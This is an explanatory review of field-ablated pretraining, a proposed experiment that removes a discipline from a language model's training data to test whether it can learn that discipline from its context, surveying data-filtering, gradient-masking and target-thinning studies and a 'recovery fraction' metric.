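# Field-ablated pretraining: removing a discipline from a model's training data to test whether it can learn new concepts from context

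## The question and the design of the experiment

Field-ablated pretraining is an experiment to test whether a language model can learn concepts from its prompt that were absent from its training data, or can only apply concepts it already has in new ways. Researchers train a model on a large body of text from which they have removed one whole discipline, such as linear algebra. They then put the discipline in the trained model's prompt, as examples, a textbook or raw evidence, and measure whether the model can use, extend or rediscover it. Nobody appears to have run the full experiment on a model capable of research, though several groups have run parts of it. The result matters for automated research because research sometimes needs a concept that no earlier text contains.

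### Weights and context

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) trillions of times, in text of all kinds. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make later predictions slightly better. The weights come to store facts, turns of phrase and methods of calculation. They stop changing when training ends, so any new information after that comes through the model's context, the text that a user or program supplies when using it.

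*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes in-context learning as the ability to perform new tasks from a few input–output examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. For example, if a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short" and ends with "big", almost any model will output "small".

"Learning" is a doubtful word for what happened there, because the model already had the antonyms and the examples only indicated which of its many skills the user wanted. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) classifies such tasks (its standard case is naming a country's capital) as parametric knowledge retrieval, since the query and the knowledge in the weights are enough to produce an answer. It separates them from tasks that depend on the content of a supplied passage. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses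 a related pair of terms from earlier research, "task retrieval" and "task learning". Field ablation is a way to test for learning rather than retrieval, since the model cannot retrieve a skill if it is not in the weights.

### Why a right answer from an ordinary model settles little

If a commercial model correctly answers a hard question about eigenvectors when given a chapter on them in its prompt, it may have learned the concept from the chapter. But it also saw eigenvectors in a great many textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts during pretraining, and it could have answered from that knowledge. Even if the model fails when asked again without the chapter, the chapter may have taught it the concept or may only have helped it recall what it had learned in pretraining.

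Some evaluators disguise known material. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) removes the technical vocabulary from landmark discoveries and poses them as puzzles, so that a model has fewer cues to recite from. Others write new material. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had experts write long contexts on subjects such as the complete legal system of a fictional country, and confirmed that a model without the context solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

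That last figure nearly rules out recall of the answers. But a model that has learned about precedent, liability and jurisdiction from real legal texts only has to fill in new particulars to understand an invented law. Better fiction can't fully avoid this problem, because the people who write and grade it have to understand it too. To present a model with concepts that are new to it, researchers have to remove those concepts from its pretraining data.

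### The models and what goes into their context

The design needs three models. Two of them are the field-ablated model, which is trained on text without the discipline, and its unablated twin, which has the same architecture and training budget but is trained on text that includes the discipline. Researchers have already trained such twins for narrower removals. For example, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compares a model trained on text without the programming language Rust with one trained on the unfiltered text.

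The third model is a control for sheer quantity. Removing a discipline also shrinks the training text, and a model with less to learn from may be slightly worse at everything. So the experimenters remove the same amount of text at random and train another model on what remains. For a small field this control will probably score much like the twin, and a whole extra training run may look like a waste. For a field as large as mathematics it would be hard to interpret the results without it. Even then the match is imperfect, since random web pages are not as rich in careful argument as mathematics is, and an ablated model could lose some general skill at reasoning along with the field. Tests on unrelated subjects would show whether that had happened. (A cheaper substitute for the whole procedure, unlearning, changes an already trained model so that it loses, or stops showing, the chosen knowledge.)

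Each model then takes the same test under four conditions. Let the missing field be the motion of the planets:

- Nothing in the context but the question. This is the closed-book test.
- Worked examples: solved problems that go from a planet's distance to the length of its year, with no statement of the rule.
- A textbook that states the laws of planetary motion and explains them.
- Raw evidence only, here a long table of dated positions of the planets in the sky, with no theory attached.

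The conditions with material about the field in the context are open-book tests.

An ablated model still has arithmetic, geometry, ordinary language and a general ability to pick up patterns from a prompt, and it needs these to learn the missing concepts. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) states that in-context learning can work only if the test tasks are not totally unrelated to the pretraining tasks. An experimenter who deleted all of mathematics and then gave the model a table of planetary positions would learn little from the model's failure. The experimenter therefore has to remove the concepts being tested and keep the tools a person would need to learn them.

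### Four levels of acquisition

"Can the model learn the field from context?" runs together several abilities of very different difficulty. Planetary motion supplies an example of each.

The lowest level is looking up a stated fact. For example, the textbook states that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, and the question is how the year depends on the distance. A model could answer correctly by matching words.

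Applying means using the statement on a case the book does not contain. For example, if a planet is four times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, its year lasts eight Earth years, because the cube of 4 is 64 and the square root of 64 is 8.

Extending means working out something the text doesn't state. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) points out that Kepler's laws are pure geometry and kinematics, without the concept of force. Suppose the textbook stops at Kepler's laws and the model still has the ordinary mechanics of falling and circling bodies. A body that moves in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². Kepler's third law makes T² equal to kr³ for some constant k, so the acceleration is 4π²/(kr²), and whatever pulls on the planets must weaken with the square of the distance. The algebra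 takes two lines, and the hard part is thinking to look for a pull at all and then guessing that the same pull brings down an apple. Newton's guess can be checked against the Moon, which is about 60 Earth radii away and does accelerate towards the Earth at about 1/3,600 of the rate an apple does, as the guess predicts. Newton went on to predict tides and the orbits of comets.

In rediscovery, the context contains evidence but no theory. For example, the model gets the table of planetary positions that Tycho Brahe recorded over about twenty years and has to derive the three laws that Kepler found in them. Dou and colleagues included a weaker version of this step in their benchmark, where some tasks require finding a pattern in experimental data instead of applying a given rule. That category was the hardest for the models they tested.

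The levels differ in how much the context supplies, and a model's score may drop sharply from one to the next. Success at looking up and applying concepts would show that the model can use what it reads, but claims about automated discovery depend on whether it can extend and rediscover them.

### The recovery fraction

Raw scores from different tests are hard to compare, so the design uses a ratio. Write a for the ablated model's score and u for the twin's, with the subscript 0 for the closed-book test and c for the open-book test. The recovery fraction is

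R = (a_c − a_0) / (u_c − a_0).

The numerator of R is the amount the context adds to the ablated model's score. The denominator is the twin's open-book score minus the ablated model's closed-book score. R is 0 if the context doesn't help, and 1 if it lets the ablated model match the open-book score of the twin, which also has the field in its weights. R can fall below 0 when a long textbook distracts the model and lowers its score.

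As an illustration, with invented scores:

| Model | Closed-book | Open-book, with textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Field-ablated model | 25% | 55% |
| Unablated twin | 65% | 85% |
| Control with random text removed | 62% | 80% |

Here R = (55 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 30/60 = 0.5, so the textbook closes half the gap. If we compared against the random-removal control instead of the twin, R would be 30/55, or about 0.55. A little of the shortfall therefore comes from training on less text, and most of it from lacking the field.

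The twin must get the textbook too, so that the two models differ only in what pretraining put into their weights. The book raises the twin's score by 20 points in this example, because it fixes the notation and supplies details that the twin's weights hold only roughly. Comparing the ablated model with the book to the twin without it would give (55 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 0.75. On a test made up entirely of looking things up, the ablated model might reach 90% with the book, and this faulty formula would then show the model recovering more than 160% of the missing field.

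Subtracting a_0 corrects for guessing, since random choice among four options gives 25% accuracy. It also corrects for any knowledge of the field that the filter missed and that shows up in closed-book answers. It does not correct for leaked fragments that become useful only in combination with the textbook, and those would inflate R.

Reports should give the raw scores alongside R, because R becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If the twin scores 30% and the ablated model's closed-book score is 25%, a change of two points in a_c moves R by 0.4. A small denominator also means that the twin itself can hardly do the task, so even R = 1 would be poor evidence of learning. Reports should also give a separate R for each level of acquisition. A model that recovers everything in looking up and nothing in extension averages 0.5, as does a model that recovers half at each level, but the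 two would have quite different prospects as researchers.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive by itself at general relativity, the theory of gravitation that Einstein reached in 1915. He meant this as a criterion for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In an earlier interview, which *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes, he had asked whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, and judged the systems of the time "still pretty far away" from that kind of invention.

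*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026), published in the May issue of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, outlines a protocol, which the remark at the summit lacked. Developers submit their system's architecture and training procedure to a testing team. An expert committee then picks a historical breakthrough, which the developers do not know in advance, and assembles a dataset of everything known before it. The system may train on this dataset and consult it again during the test, and the testers check that it has access to nothing else. They then give the system the problems that troubled scientists of the period.

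The system can also ask for experiments. A team of experts, acting as its research assistants, gives it the results if the experiment was done or was possible at the time. Otherwise, they say so, and the system may propose its own approach, which the team must then carry out. The run ends when the system announces a solution, right or wrong, or gives up. To pass, it must produce a solution formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or a better one.

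Benrimoh and colleagues leave open the time limits, the choice of experts and the number of breakthroughs a system must reproduce, and they expect contamination of the dataset by later knowledge to be a serious difficulty. They also warn that testers may inadvertently provide a "guiding hand" in how they word the problem. This warning applies fully to the raw-evidence condition above, since a table that gives the planets' positions as seen from the Sun, instead of from the Earth, already contains Copernicus's discovery.

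The Einstein Test and the field-ablation design answer different questions. The Einstein Test records only whether the system makes the rediscovery, and it has no twin model for comparison. Because the system may both train on the dataset and reread it, a pass would not show whether it relied on what it learned in training or on what it read in context. That distinction hardly matters for judging a complete artificial scientist, but it matters more than anything else in the protocol for finding out what a model can do with context.

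Testing on past discoveries also helps to interpret a failure to make new ones. If AI systems produce no new theory of Einstein's rank, the systems may be incapable of it, or physics may have run out of simple theories that anyone can test. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that historical reconstruction helps to tell these explanations apart, because in those cases the simple theory is known to exist. If a system could rediscover the old theories but still found no new ones, the second explanation would become more likely.

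Steven Byrnes suggested removing a discipline from the training data, instead of cutting the data off at a date, in the discussion under the blog post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He imagines a model trained without linear algebra, or anything that builds on it, that is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context and has to answer tricky questions the books don't cover. He predicts that the model would fail, because he thinks real understanding of interlocking concepts has to be stored in the weights, and he adds that nobody has done the experiment.

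### A field or a date

Byrnes treats removing linear algebra from the training data as equivalent to training on text from before linear algebra existed. That may be close enough for his argument, but the two differ considerably as experiments.

A model with an early knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data should include no text, loses every later subject, along with modern prose and most of the text ever written. Its twin therefore has to learn from entirely different text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), for example, compares a model trained on pre-1931 text with a "modern twin" trained on the web. If such an early-cutoff model fails, the missing concept is only one of many possible causes.

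A cutoff also leaves in place whatever the field had achieved by that date. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and the curved geometry that general relativity needed was half a century old. A system that got from there to general relativity would have done something extraordinary, but it would have extended a field it already knew, at a time when the field was ready for that step.

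Work on forecasting models shows that such familiarity can help a model even when the test data are new. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested thirteen forecasting methods on data that appeared only after the newest model's release, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The pretrained models had their largest advantage on weekly counts of visits to Wikipedia pages, with an error 28% below that of the best classical method. Wikipedia page visits make up most of one leading model's pretraining data, according to its developers. These models predict numbers rather than text, and the pattern depends heavily on one domain, but the same distinction applies to language models. A cutoff date can keep particular answers out of the training data while leaving the model familiar with the subject.

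Removing a field, unlike imposing a date cutoff, leaves the model with knowledge of the modern world, modern prose and the neighbouring sciences. The model loses one subject, from its origins to the present, and differs from its twin in little else. This makes the comparison much cleaner but the removal harder. A cutoff requires a reliable date for each document, whereas taking out linear algebra requires deciding where the subject stops, when quantum mechanics, computer graphics and the theory of language models all depend on it.

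## Filtering a discipline out of the training text

A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to mark by hand where a discipline begins and ends, so researchers use a filter, a program that scores each document or token and drops whatever seems to belong to the unwanted subject. Most people who have built such filters work on AI safety and want a model that cannot help anyone make a weapon, so they mainly ask whether the model stays ignorant of the subject. To find out, they have had to train field-ablated models alongside matching models trained on unfiltered text. One group also put the missing material back into the model's context.

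### How a filter works

A filter starts from examples of text to remove and text to keep. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove the specialist biological knowledge closest to biological weapons. They had 24,453 scientific papers on that subject and 66,360 on the rest of biology. A language model extracted technical terms from the first group, and the researchers kept the terms that were rare enough in the second, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

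Checking a document against a blocklist is string matching, which takes little enough compute to run on hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues flagged every document that contained at least two blocklisted terms. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist had a recall of 98%, meaning it caught nearly all the documents on the target subject. Its precision was only 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were not on that subject.

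A classifier is a small neural network trained on labelled documents to output the probability that a new one belongs to the subject. It can do better than a blocklist because it takes the surrounding words into account. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of "virus", which may belong to medicine or computer security. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on about 198,000 documents, including papers rewritten as lectures, exams and magazine articles so that it would also recognise the subject outside scientific journals. They ran it only on documents the blocklist had flagged, and the whole procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the language model.

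Someone then has to choose a threshold, the probability above which the filter removes a document. The two-stage filter removed 4.96% of the documents in the last stage of training with a threshold of 0.0105, and 2.02% with a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold misses fewer of the documents it is meant to catch but discards more unrelated ones. A random sample of what the 0.0105 threshold removed included a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short, a news report on oil prices and a forum question about making software hard to reverse-engineer. Such losses are acceptable when the goal is safety, but they matter more in an experiment on learning, because the discarded text might have taught the model some of what it would need to learn the field.

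The last choice is whether to remove whole documents or single tokens. A subject is rarely confined to documents about it. In the collection of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. In the pages their document classifier marked as medical, about half of the tokens were about something else. A document filter therefore has to either leave many scattered mentions in place or delete a lot of unrelated text. A token filter can remove a remark about food poisoning from a recipe and keep the rest.

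### Removing a slice of biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science. The strictest filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. A gentler filter also used the classifier in the final stage. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, to match the number of tokens used for the unablated twin.

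The closed-book test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions written by specialists. It serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge by asking for facts that are harmless in themselves but tend to go with it. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other language models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a cloze version, in which they calculated how probable the model made each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options side by side.

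| Filter | Biology proxy, multiple choice | Biology proxy, cloze | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unablated twin) | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist alone throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25%, so on the cloze test the strictly filtered model showed no measurable knowledge of the subject. On multiple choice, the same model still beat guessing by more than half as much as its twin did. Some of that margin may come from general tricks for eliminating wrong options, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect of distorting their multiple-choice results elsewhere. General ability hardly changed. The strict filter's largest loss on the four benchmarks was 1.7 points, on exam questions from 57 subjects, some of them biological.

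A filter might also lower a model's score by reducing its practice with the test format, because it removes many exam-style documents along with the biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained both the twin and a filtered model further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, which they had first screened with the blocklist. The twin rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%. Both gained about two points and the gap stayed at nearly ten, so the filtered model did lack the knowledge.

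That gap is small for an experiment on learning. Even the twin answered only slightly more than a third of the cloze questions correctly, and a recovery fraction calculated from these scores would have a denominator of only about 12 points.

### The same models with the book open

For their open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write a new four-option question from each of 1,000 abstracts of papers on the removed subject. Each question was meant to have one right answer that an expert would know without help, and to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Every model took the test without a supporting passage (closed-book) and with a passage containing the answer in the model's context (open-book).

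With a filtered model and an unfiltered one, this gives all the scores needed to calculate a recovery fraction. O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores and report that both filtered and unfiltered models perform well with the passage in context. They do not calculate a recovery fraction, but their description suggests a high one. The filtered models had trained on almost nothing about the subject, yet they could still use a dense scientific abstract on it.

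The models mostly looked up answers in the abstract, which is the lowest of the four levels of acquisition. Claude was told to write questions at the level of a doctoral exam, which would take deep understanding and solid background knowledge to answer. A few questions may therefore need a step of inference between the abstract and the right option. But Claude was also told that the paper had to contain the answer, and the multiple-choice format shows the model the right answer alongside three wrong ones.

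Looking up an answer takes very little understanding. If a passage states that the protein blick binds to the receptor dax, a reader who doesn't know what a receptor is can still say what blick binds to, but would need the concept to predict what happens in a cell that has no dax. The filtered models probably had the concept, since the filter targeted one slice of biology and its designers meant to spare the rest. The models had lost facts about particular organisms and methods but kept concepts such as genes, proteins and infection. The test therefore resembles the invented legal systems of CL-bench, where a model fills in new details under concepts it already has. Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra concerns interlocking concepts and questions that the textbooks don't answer, so the open-book result is little evidence for or against it.

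O'Brien and colleagues also treated some models with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity when the text concerns the forbidden subject. Circuit breaking and filtering had broadly similar effects in the closed-book tests. In the open-book test, however, models with circuit breaking tended to fail even when the text they were given contained the answer. A model that only lacks knowledge can still read about the subject, but circuit breaking interferes with the reading too. Studies of learning from context therefore need models that lack the knowledge, rather than models that suppress it.

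In the other test, the prompt contained 16 solved questions followed by a new one, which is close to the worked-examples condition of the full experiment. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered twin. This is expected in a subject made up of separate facts, because sixteen facts about some viruses don't imply a seventeenth about another. In a subject with rules, such as planetary motion, solved problems reveal much more about how to solve the next one. The choice of field therefore limits what such an experiment can find, and a list of specialist facts is a poor choice for testing anything beyond looking up facts.

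O'Brien and colleagues see the open-book result as a weakness in a safeguard, since a user with a search tool could restore the knowledge that the filter removed. They also see a use for it, because a company could offer a filtered model to everyone and give trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. That would require the model to apply the database to real problems, and the open-book test gives evidence only that the model could look things up.

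### Removing medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford removed a much larger subject, medicine, and tried to keep biology. They decided what counted as medicine mainly by the topics that come up in medical exams. They included human physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. Another team could have chosen differently with equally good reasons, and every later claim about what a model without medicine can do depends on this choice.

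They labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable topic. They picked out 600 medical features in an existing model and labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of them very strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Labelling an entire corpus this way would take too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels and used it instead.

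Rathi and Radford then compared two treatments of the marked tokens. With masking, the medical words stay in the text, but the model's predictions of them are left out of the training loss. With removal, a blank marker replaces them. Masking keeps the sentences coherent, but the model still uses the medical words to predict the words around them, and Rathi and Radford point out that it may form some idea of their meaning. Removal is therefore better suited to a field-ablation experiment, where the concepts are supposed to be new to the model.

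The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. When the researchers asked for a free answer on how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model listed symptoms, while the model trained with removal described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. That model seems to lack the concept of a cold as an illness, not just a fact about a virus. The filtered models could repeat medical words from a question, but they almost always used them wrongly.

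A simple classifier that read the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as one that read the unfiltered model's. In small models, however, token filtering made it much harder to tell neurology from infectious disease. These models still represented medical text as different from other text, but they represented little of the distinctions between medical fields, which a medical textbook in the context would have to supply.

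Rathi and Radford found that token removal and document filtering both became more effective as models grew, because filtered models gained less medical ability from each increase in computation. They trained models from 61 million parameters upwards and measured each one's loss on medical articles, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text. They then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal, it would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation the filtered model had used. For document filtering, it would need about 1/30.

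That trend favours the full experiment, but it covers only small models. Rathi and Radford warn that it might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn the subject from the few passages a filter misses or from a handful of examples in its context. Field ablation is meant to measure this ability to learn from context, which they leave for others to test.

In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Researchers therefore can't save money by taking a half-trained ordinary model and filtering only the rest of its training text.

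The largest token-filtered models did slightly worse on biology questions and no worse on other sciences or the humanities. In a comparison at 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same drop in medical performance, the token filter harmed biology less than the document filter did. Filtering probably harms biology both because the classifier mistakenly removes some biology text near the border with medicine and because medical text also teaches biology. Because of the second cause, even a perfect filter would do some damage. An ablated model that struggles with a medical textbook may therefore lack the biology needed to understand it.

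Anthropic published *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering* in 2025. According to Rathi and Radford, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to find whole documents with dangerous content and showed that removing them effectively suppresses knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study supports the closed-book part of the O'Brien result with a different filter.

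### Two models from one training run

Training a filtered model and its unfiltered twin requires two pretraining runs, and a control with random text removed requires a third. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, and no one would use the resulting models for research today. Some groups have therefore looked for ways to get both versions from a single run, by directing what the model learns about a subject into a part of the network that they can later switch off.

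*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Training normally computes a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction in which a small change would improve the prediction. When the model trains on a text labelled as belonging to the subject, the method sets the gradients of all the other weights to zero, so only the reserved part changes. On some of the texts that clearly belong elsewhere, it switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to predict without it. All other texts train the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

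Mislabelled text harms this method less than it harms filtering, because once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject also tends to change that part most. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they switched off the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

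Their larger test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared this method with two filters, one that dropped the biology articles and one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is the share of the unfiltered model's training compute that one could cut and still match the treated model. The penalty is negative when the treated model did better than the unfiltered one.

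| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, biology articles only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter, neighbouring subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The 7% in the first row measures how much subjects depend on each other. That filter removed no articles labelled as medicine or chemistry, yet the model still got worse at both. The negative numbers occur because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones used more of those steps on history and geography. A twin with an equal training budget is therefore not an exact match on other subjects, where the ablated model may have a slight advantage.

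Selective gradient masking removed the most biology, but it harmed the neighbouring subjects far more than the simple filter did. It also made a poor twin, because the model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before the researchers switched anything off. Only a small part of the network had learned the subject, and it had learned it inefficiently. When the researchers let biology texts change more of the shared weights, this penalty fell to 30%, but the penalty after switching off also fell, from 99% to 88%. An experimenter who wants a good twin from the same run therefore has to accept a less thorough ablation.

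In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divide the training text into sources and can switch off any one of them. Part of each layer, the backbone, is active for every text. The rest is a pool of sink neurons. Each source has its own random selection from the pool, so any one sink neuron is active for only a small fraction of the sources. In their main experiment, the sources were about six million Wikipedia articles. The model had a billion parameters, and each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sink neurons, with 100 sink neurons active for each article.

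The training procedure doesn't specify which facts the model stores where. Suppose only one article gives a village's founding date. Training on that article updates both the backbone and the article's sinks, but every other article also changes the backbone, and these changes interfere with the new fact. The sinks face much less interference, so they fit the fact first. The model then already predicts the date correctly, which leaves little training signal for the backbone to store it. Facts that many articles repeat still build up in the backbone.

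### Switching off and never having learned

If switching off part of a model gave the same result as never training it on the subject, these methods would let field ablation use far less compute. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by training comparison models without certain Wikipedia articles. They sorted the facts in those articles by whether the comparison model could still predict them, from other articles or by inference. When they switched off an article's sinks and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost the facts that the comparison model could not predict and kept the rest.

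They found the same agreement with a larger source, the seven Harry Potter books, mixed into about 3.8 billion tokens of mostly web text. With the books' sinks off, the model predicted passages from the books about as well as a model that had never trained on them, and it did no better on questions about the story. Prompts designed to extract the books' text also recovered no more from it than from the other model.

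A discipline is harder to isolate than a set of novels because its central ideas recur in thousands of documents, and this architecture puts recurring material in the backbone. If every document counted as its own source, switching off all the documents on linear algebra would probably leave much of linear algebra in place. Treating the whole discipline as one source, as with the novels, should work better, but texts on physics and computer graphics would still bring matrices into the backbone. The comparison model in the Harry Potter test had the same limitation, since it trained on web pages that may well mention the characters. Ghosal and colleagues therefore matched a model that had not been trained on the books, which is a weaker standard than matching one whose training data never mentioned the subject.

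The evidence for selective gradient masking is less favourable. With the reserved part switched off, Shilov and colleagues' model predicted biology worse than a model trained without the biology articles. This may be because the reserved part had also absorbed biology from other articles, as intended. The rest of the network may also have come to depend on the reserved part, and so perform badly on text close to biology without it. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the method erases some of the biology only superficially. However, later training on the missing subject generally restores it more slowly in filtered models, and in models with the reserved part switched off, than after ordinary unlearning.

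Two models that do equally badly on closed-book tests of a subject may still differ in how easily they learn it from context. A model that once trained on biology may have adapted its general mechanisms to the way biologists write and argue, and that adaptation might show only when it reads a biology text. This would give a switched-off model a higher recovery fraction than a model that had never trained on biology. Giving both models the same textbook and comparing their scores would test this directly. Shilov and colleagues expect their switched-off model to be able to use information in its context, as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could, but they did not test it.

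Most of these models have a context too short for a textbook, or even a chapter on eigenvectors, though an abstract and a question fit easily. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on stretches of 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words), as did Rathi and Radford, and Ghosal and colleagues used half that length.

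## Withholding a skill's examples and then returning them

A filter for medicine always leaves some doubt about what it missed, because nobody can list every web page that helped a model learn what an infection is. Chess avoids this problem because a short program can check whether a king is under attack in any position, so an experimenter can withhold every example of answering an attack and later put them all back. Marosi and Antal did this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They ran similar experiments on Othello, molecules written as text, bracket sequences and web text, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They measured how much of a skill a model learns from the rest of its training data, and how much data it needs once the skill's examples return.

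### Thinning the targets

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token, which then becomes part of the input for predicting later ones. Target thinning removes certain tokens as prediction targets but keeps them in the input. The chess models are trained on games written as sequences of moves, one token each. On about 7% of boards, the side to move is in check, meaning that an enemy piece attacks its king. That side must move the king to safety, capture the attacker or block the attack. Marosi and Antal counted only a fraction f of these replies in the training loss. At f = 0, every reply to check still appears in the model's input, but training never corrects the model for predicting one badly.

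Competence, q, is the probability the model assigns to legal replies divided by the total probability it assigns to legal replies and moves that leave the king under attack.

A large model gets better at all of chess faster than a small one, so two models trained on the same number of games may respond to check differently only because one is better at chess overall. Marosi and Antal therefore compare models at equal background loss, which is the prediction error on new games at every position outside the thinned targets. Two models with the same background loss are equally good at the rest of chess, so any difference in how they respond to check should come from the thinning. In these chess models, background loss fell from about 2.8 nats early in training to about 1.6 at the end.

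Training on only 10% of the replies to check delayed the skill by 0.40 nats in models with 9.7 million parameters. These models had to become that much better at the rest of chess than models trained on all the replies before they reached a competence of 0.70 at answering check. Removing the same number of training targets at random caused no delay. The delay stayed between 0.29 and 0.49 nats from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, so experiments on small models could predict it for large ones.

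### What the rest of the corpus contributes

Marosi and Antal propose that the odds a model with a fraction f of its targets gives to a legal reply are a weighted average of the odds given by a model with all of them and a model with none, at the same background loss. Suppose that at some position the model with all its targets gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a legal reply, and the model with none gives odds of 1 to 2. With f = 0.1, the odds would be 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85.

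The same relation can be written as a shift in log odds, or logits, where logit q means ln(q/(1 − q)):

logit q(L, f) − logit q(L, 1) = ln((f + τ)/(1 + τ)).

L is the background loss, and q(L, 1) is the competence of the model that kept every target. The corpus support, τ, is how much the rest of the corpus contributes to the skill relative to what the skill's own targets add. It can be calculated from the two extreme models alone, because τ/(1 + τ) equals the never-taught model's odds divided by the fully taught model's odds. In the example, that ratio is 0.125, so τ is about 0.14. Because the calculation uses no thinned models, the formula can predict them without any fitting.

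In the chess models τ fell from about 0.15 at 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. The formula then gives these shifts:

| Share of targets kept | Early in training (τ = 0.15) | Late in training (τ = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.94 | −1.17 |
| 10% | −1.53 | −2.18 |
| None | −2.04 | −4.21 |

For f = 0.1, the early figure is ln(0.25/1.15) and the late one is ln(0.115/1.015). The deficit widens as the models improve because the fully taught model gains more from the skill's examples than the never-taught model gains from the rest of chess. Between the two losses, the fully taught model's overall odds grew fivefold, while the never-taught model's grew 1.5-fold. The same widening would explain why Rathi and Radford's filters looked more effective in larger models.

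The deprived model can improve even as its deficit widens. Suppose the fully taught model's odds of a legal reply at one position rise from 2:1 to 20:1 (invented figures). By the formula, the chance of a legal reply then rises from 30% to 69% for the model with 10% of the targets, and from 67% to 95% for the full model. Both improve, and the gap in percentage points shrinks. Whether a filter "works better at scale" therefore depends partly on which of these measures one uses.

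The shifts in the table apply to single positions. Competence over the whole test set moves less, because positions where a model is almost certain barely change the total. At f = 0.1, Marosi and Antal measured an average shift of −1.07 logits in their small chess models. Applying the formula to each position and pooling the results gave −1.03. Across 15 small thinned models, the formula's typical error was 0.039 logits. It also did reasonably well for a very different skill, naming the capitals of countries, in 7-billion-parameter models that kept 30% of the relevant targets. The error there was 0.14 logits, less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting weights.

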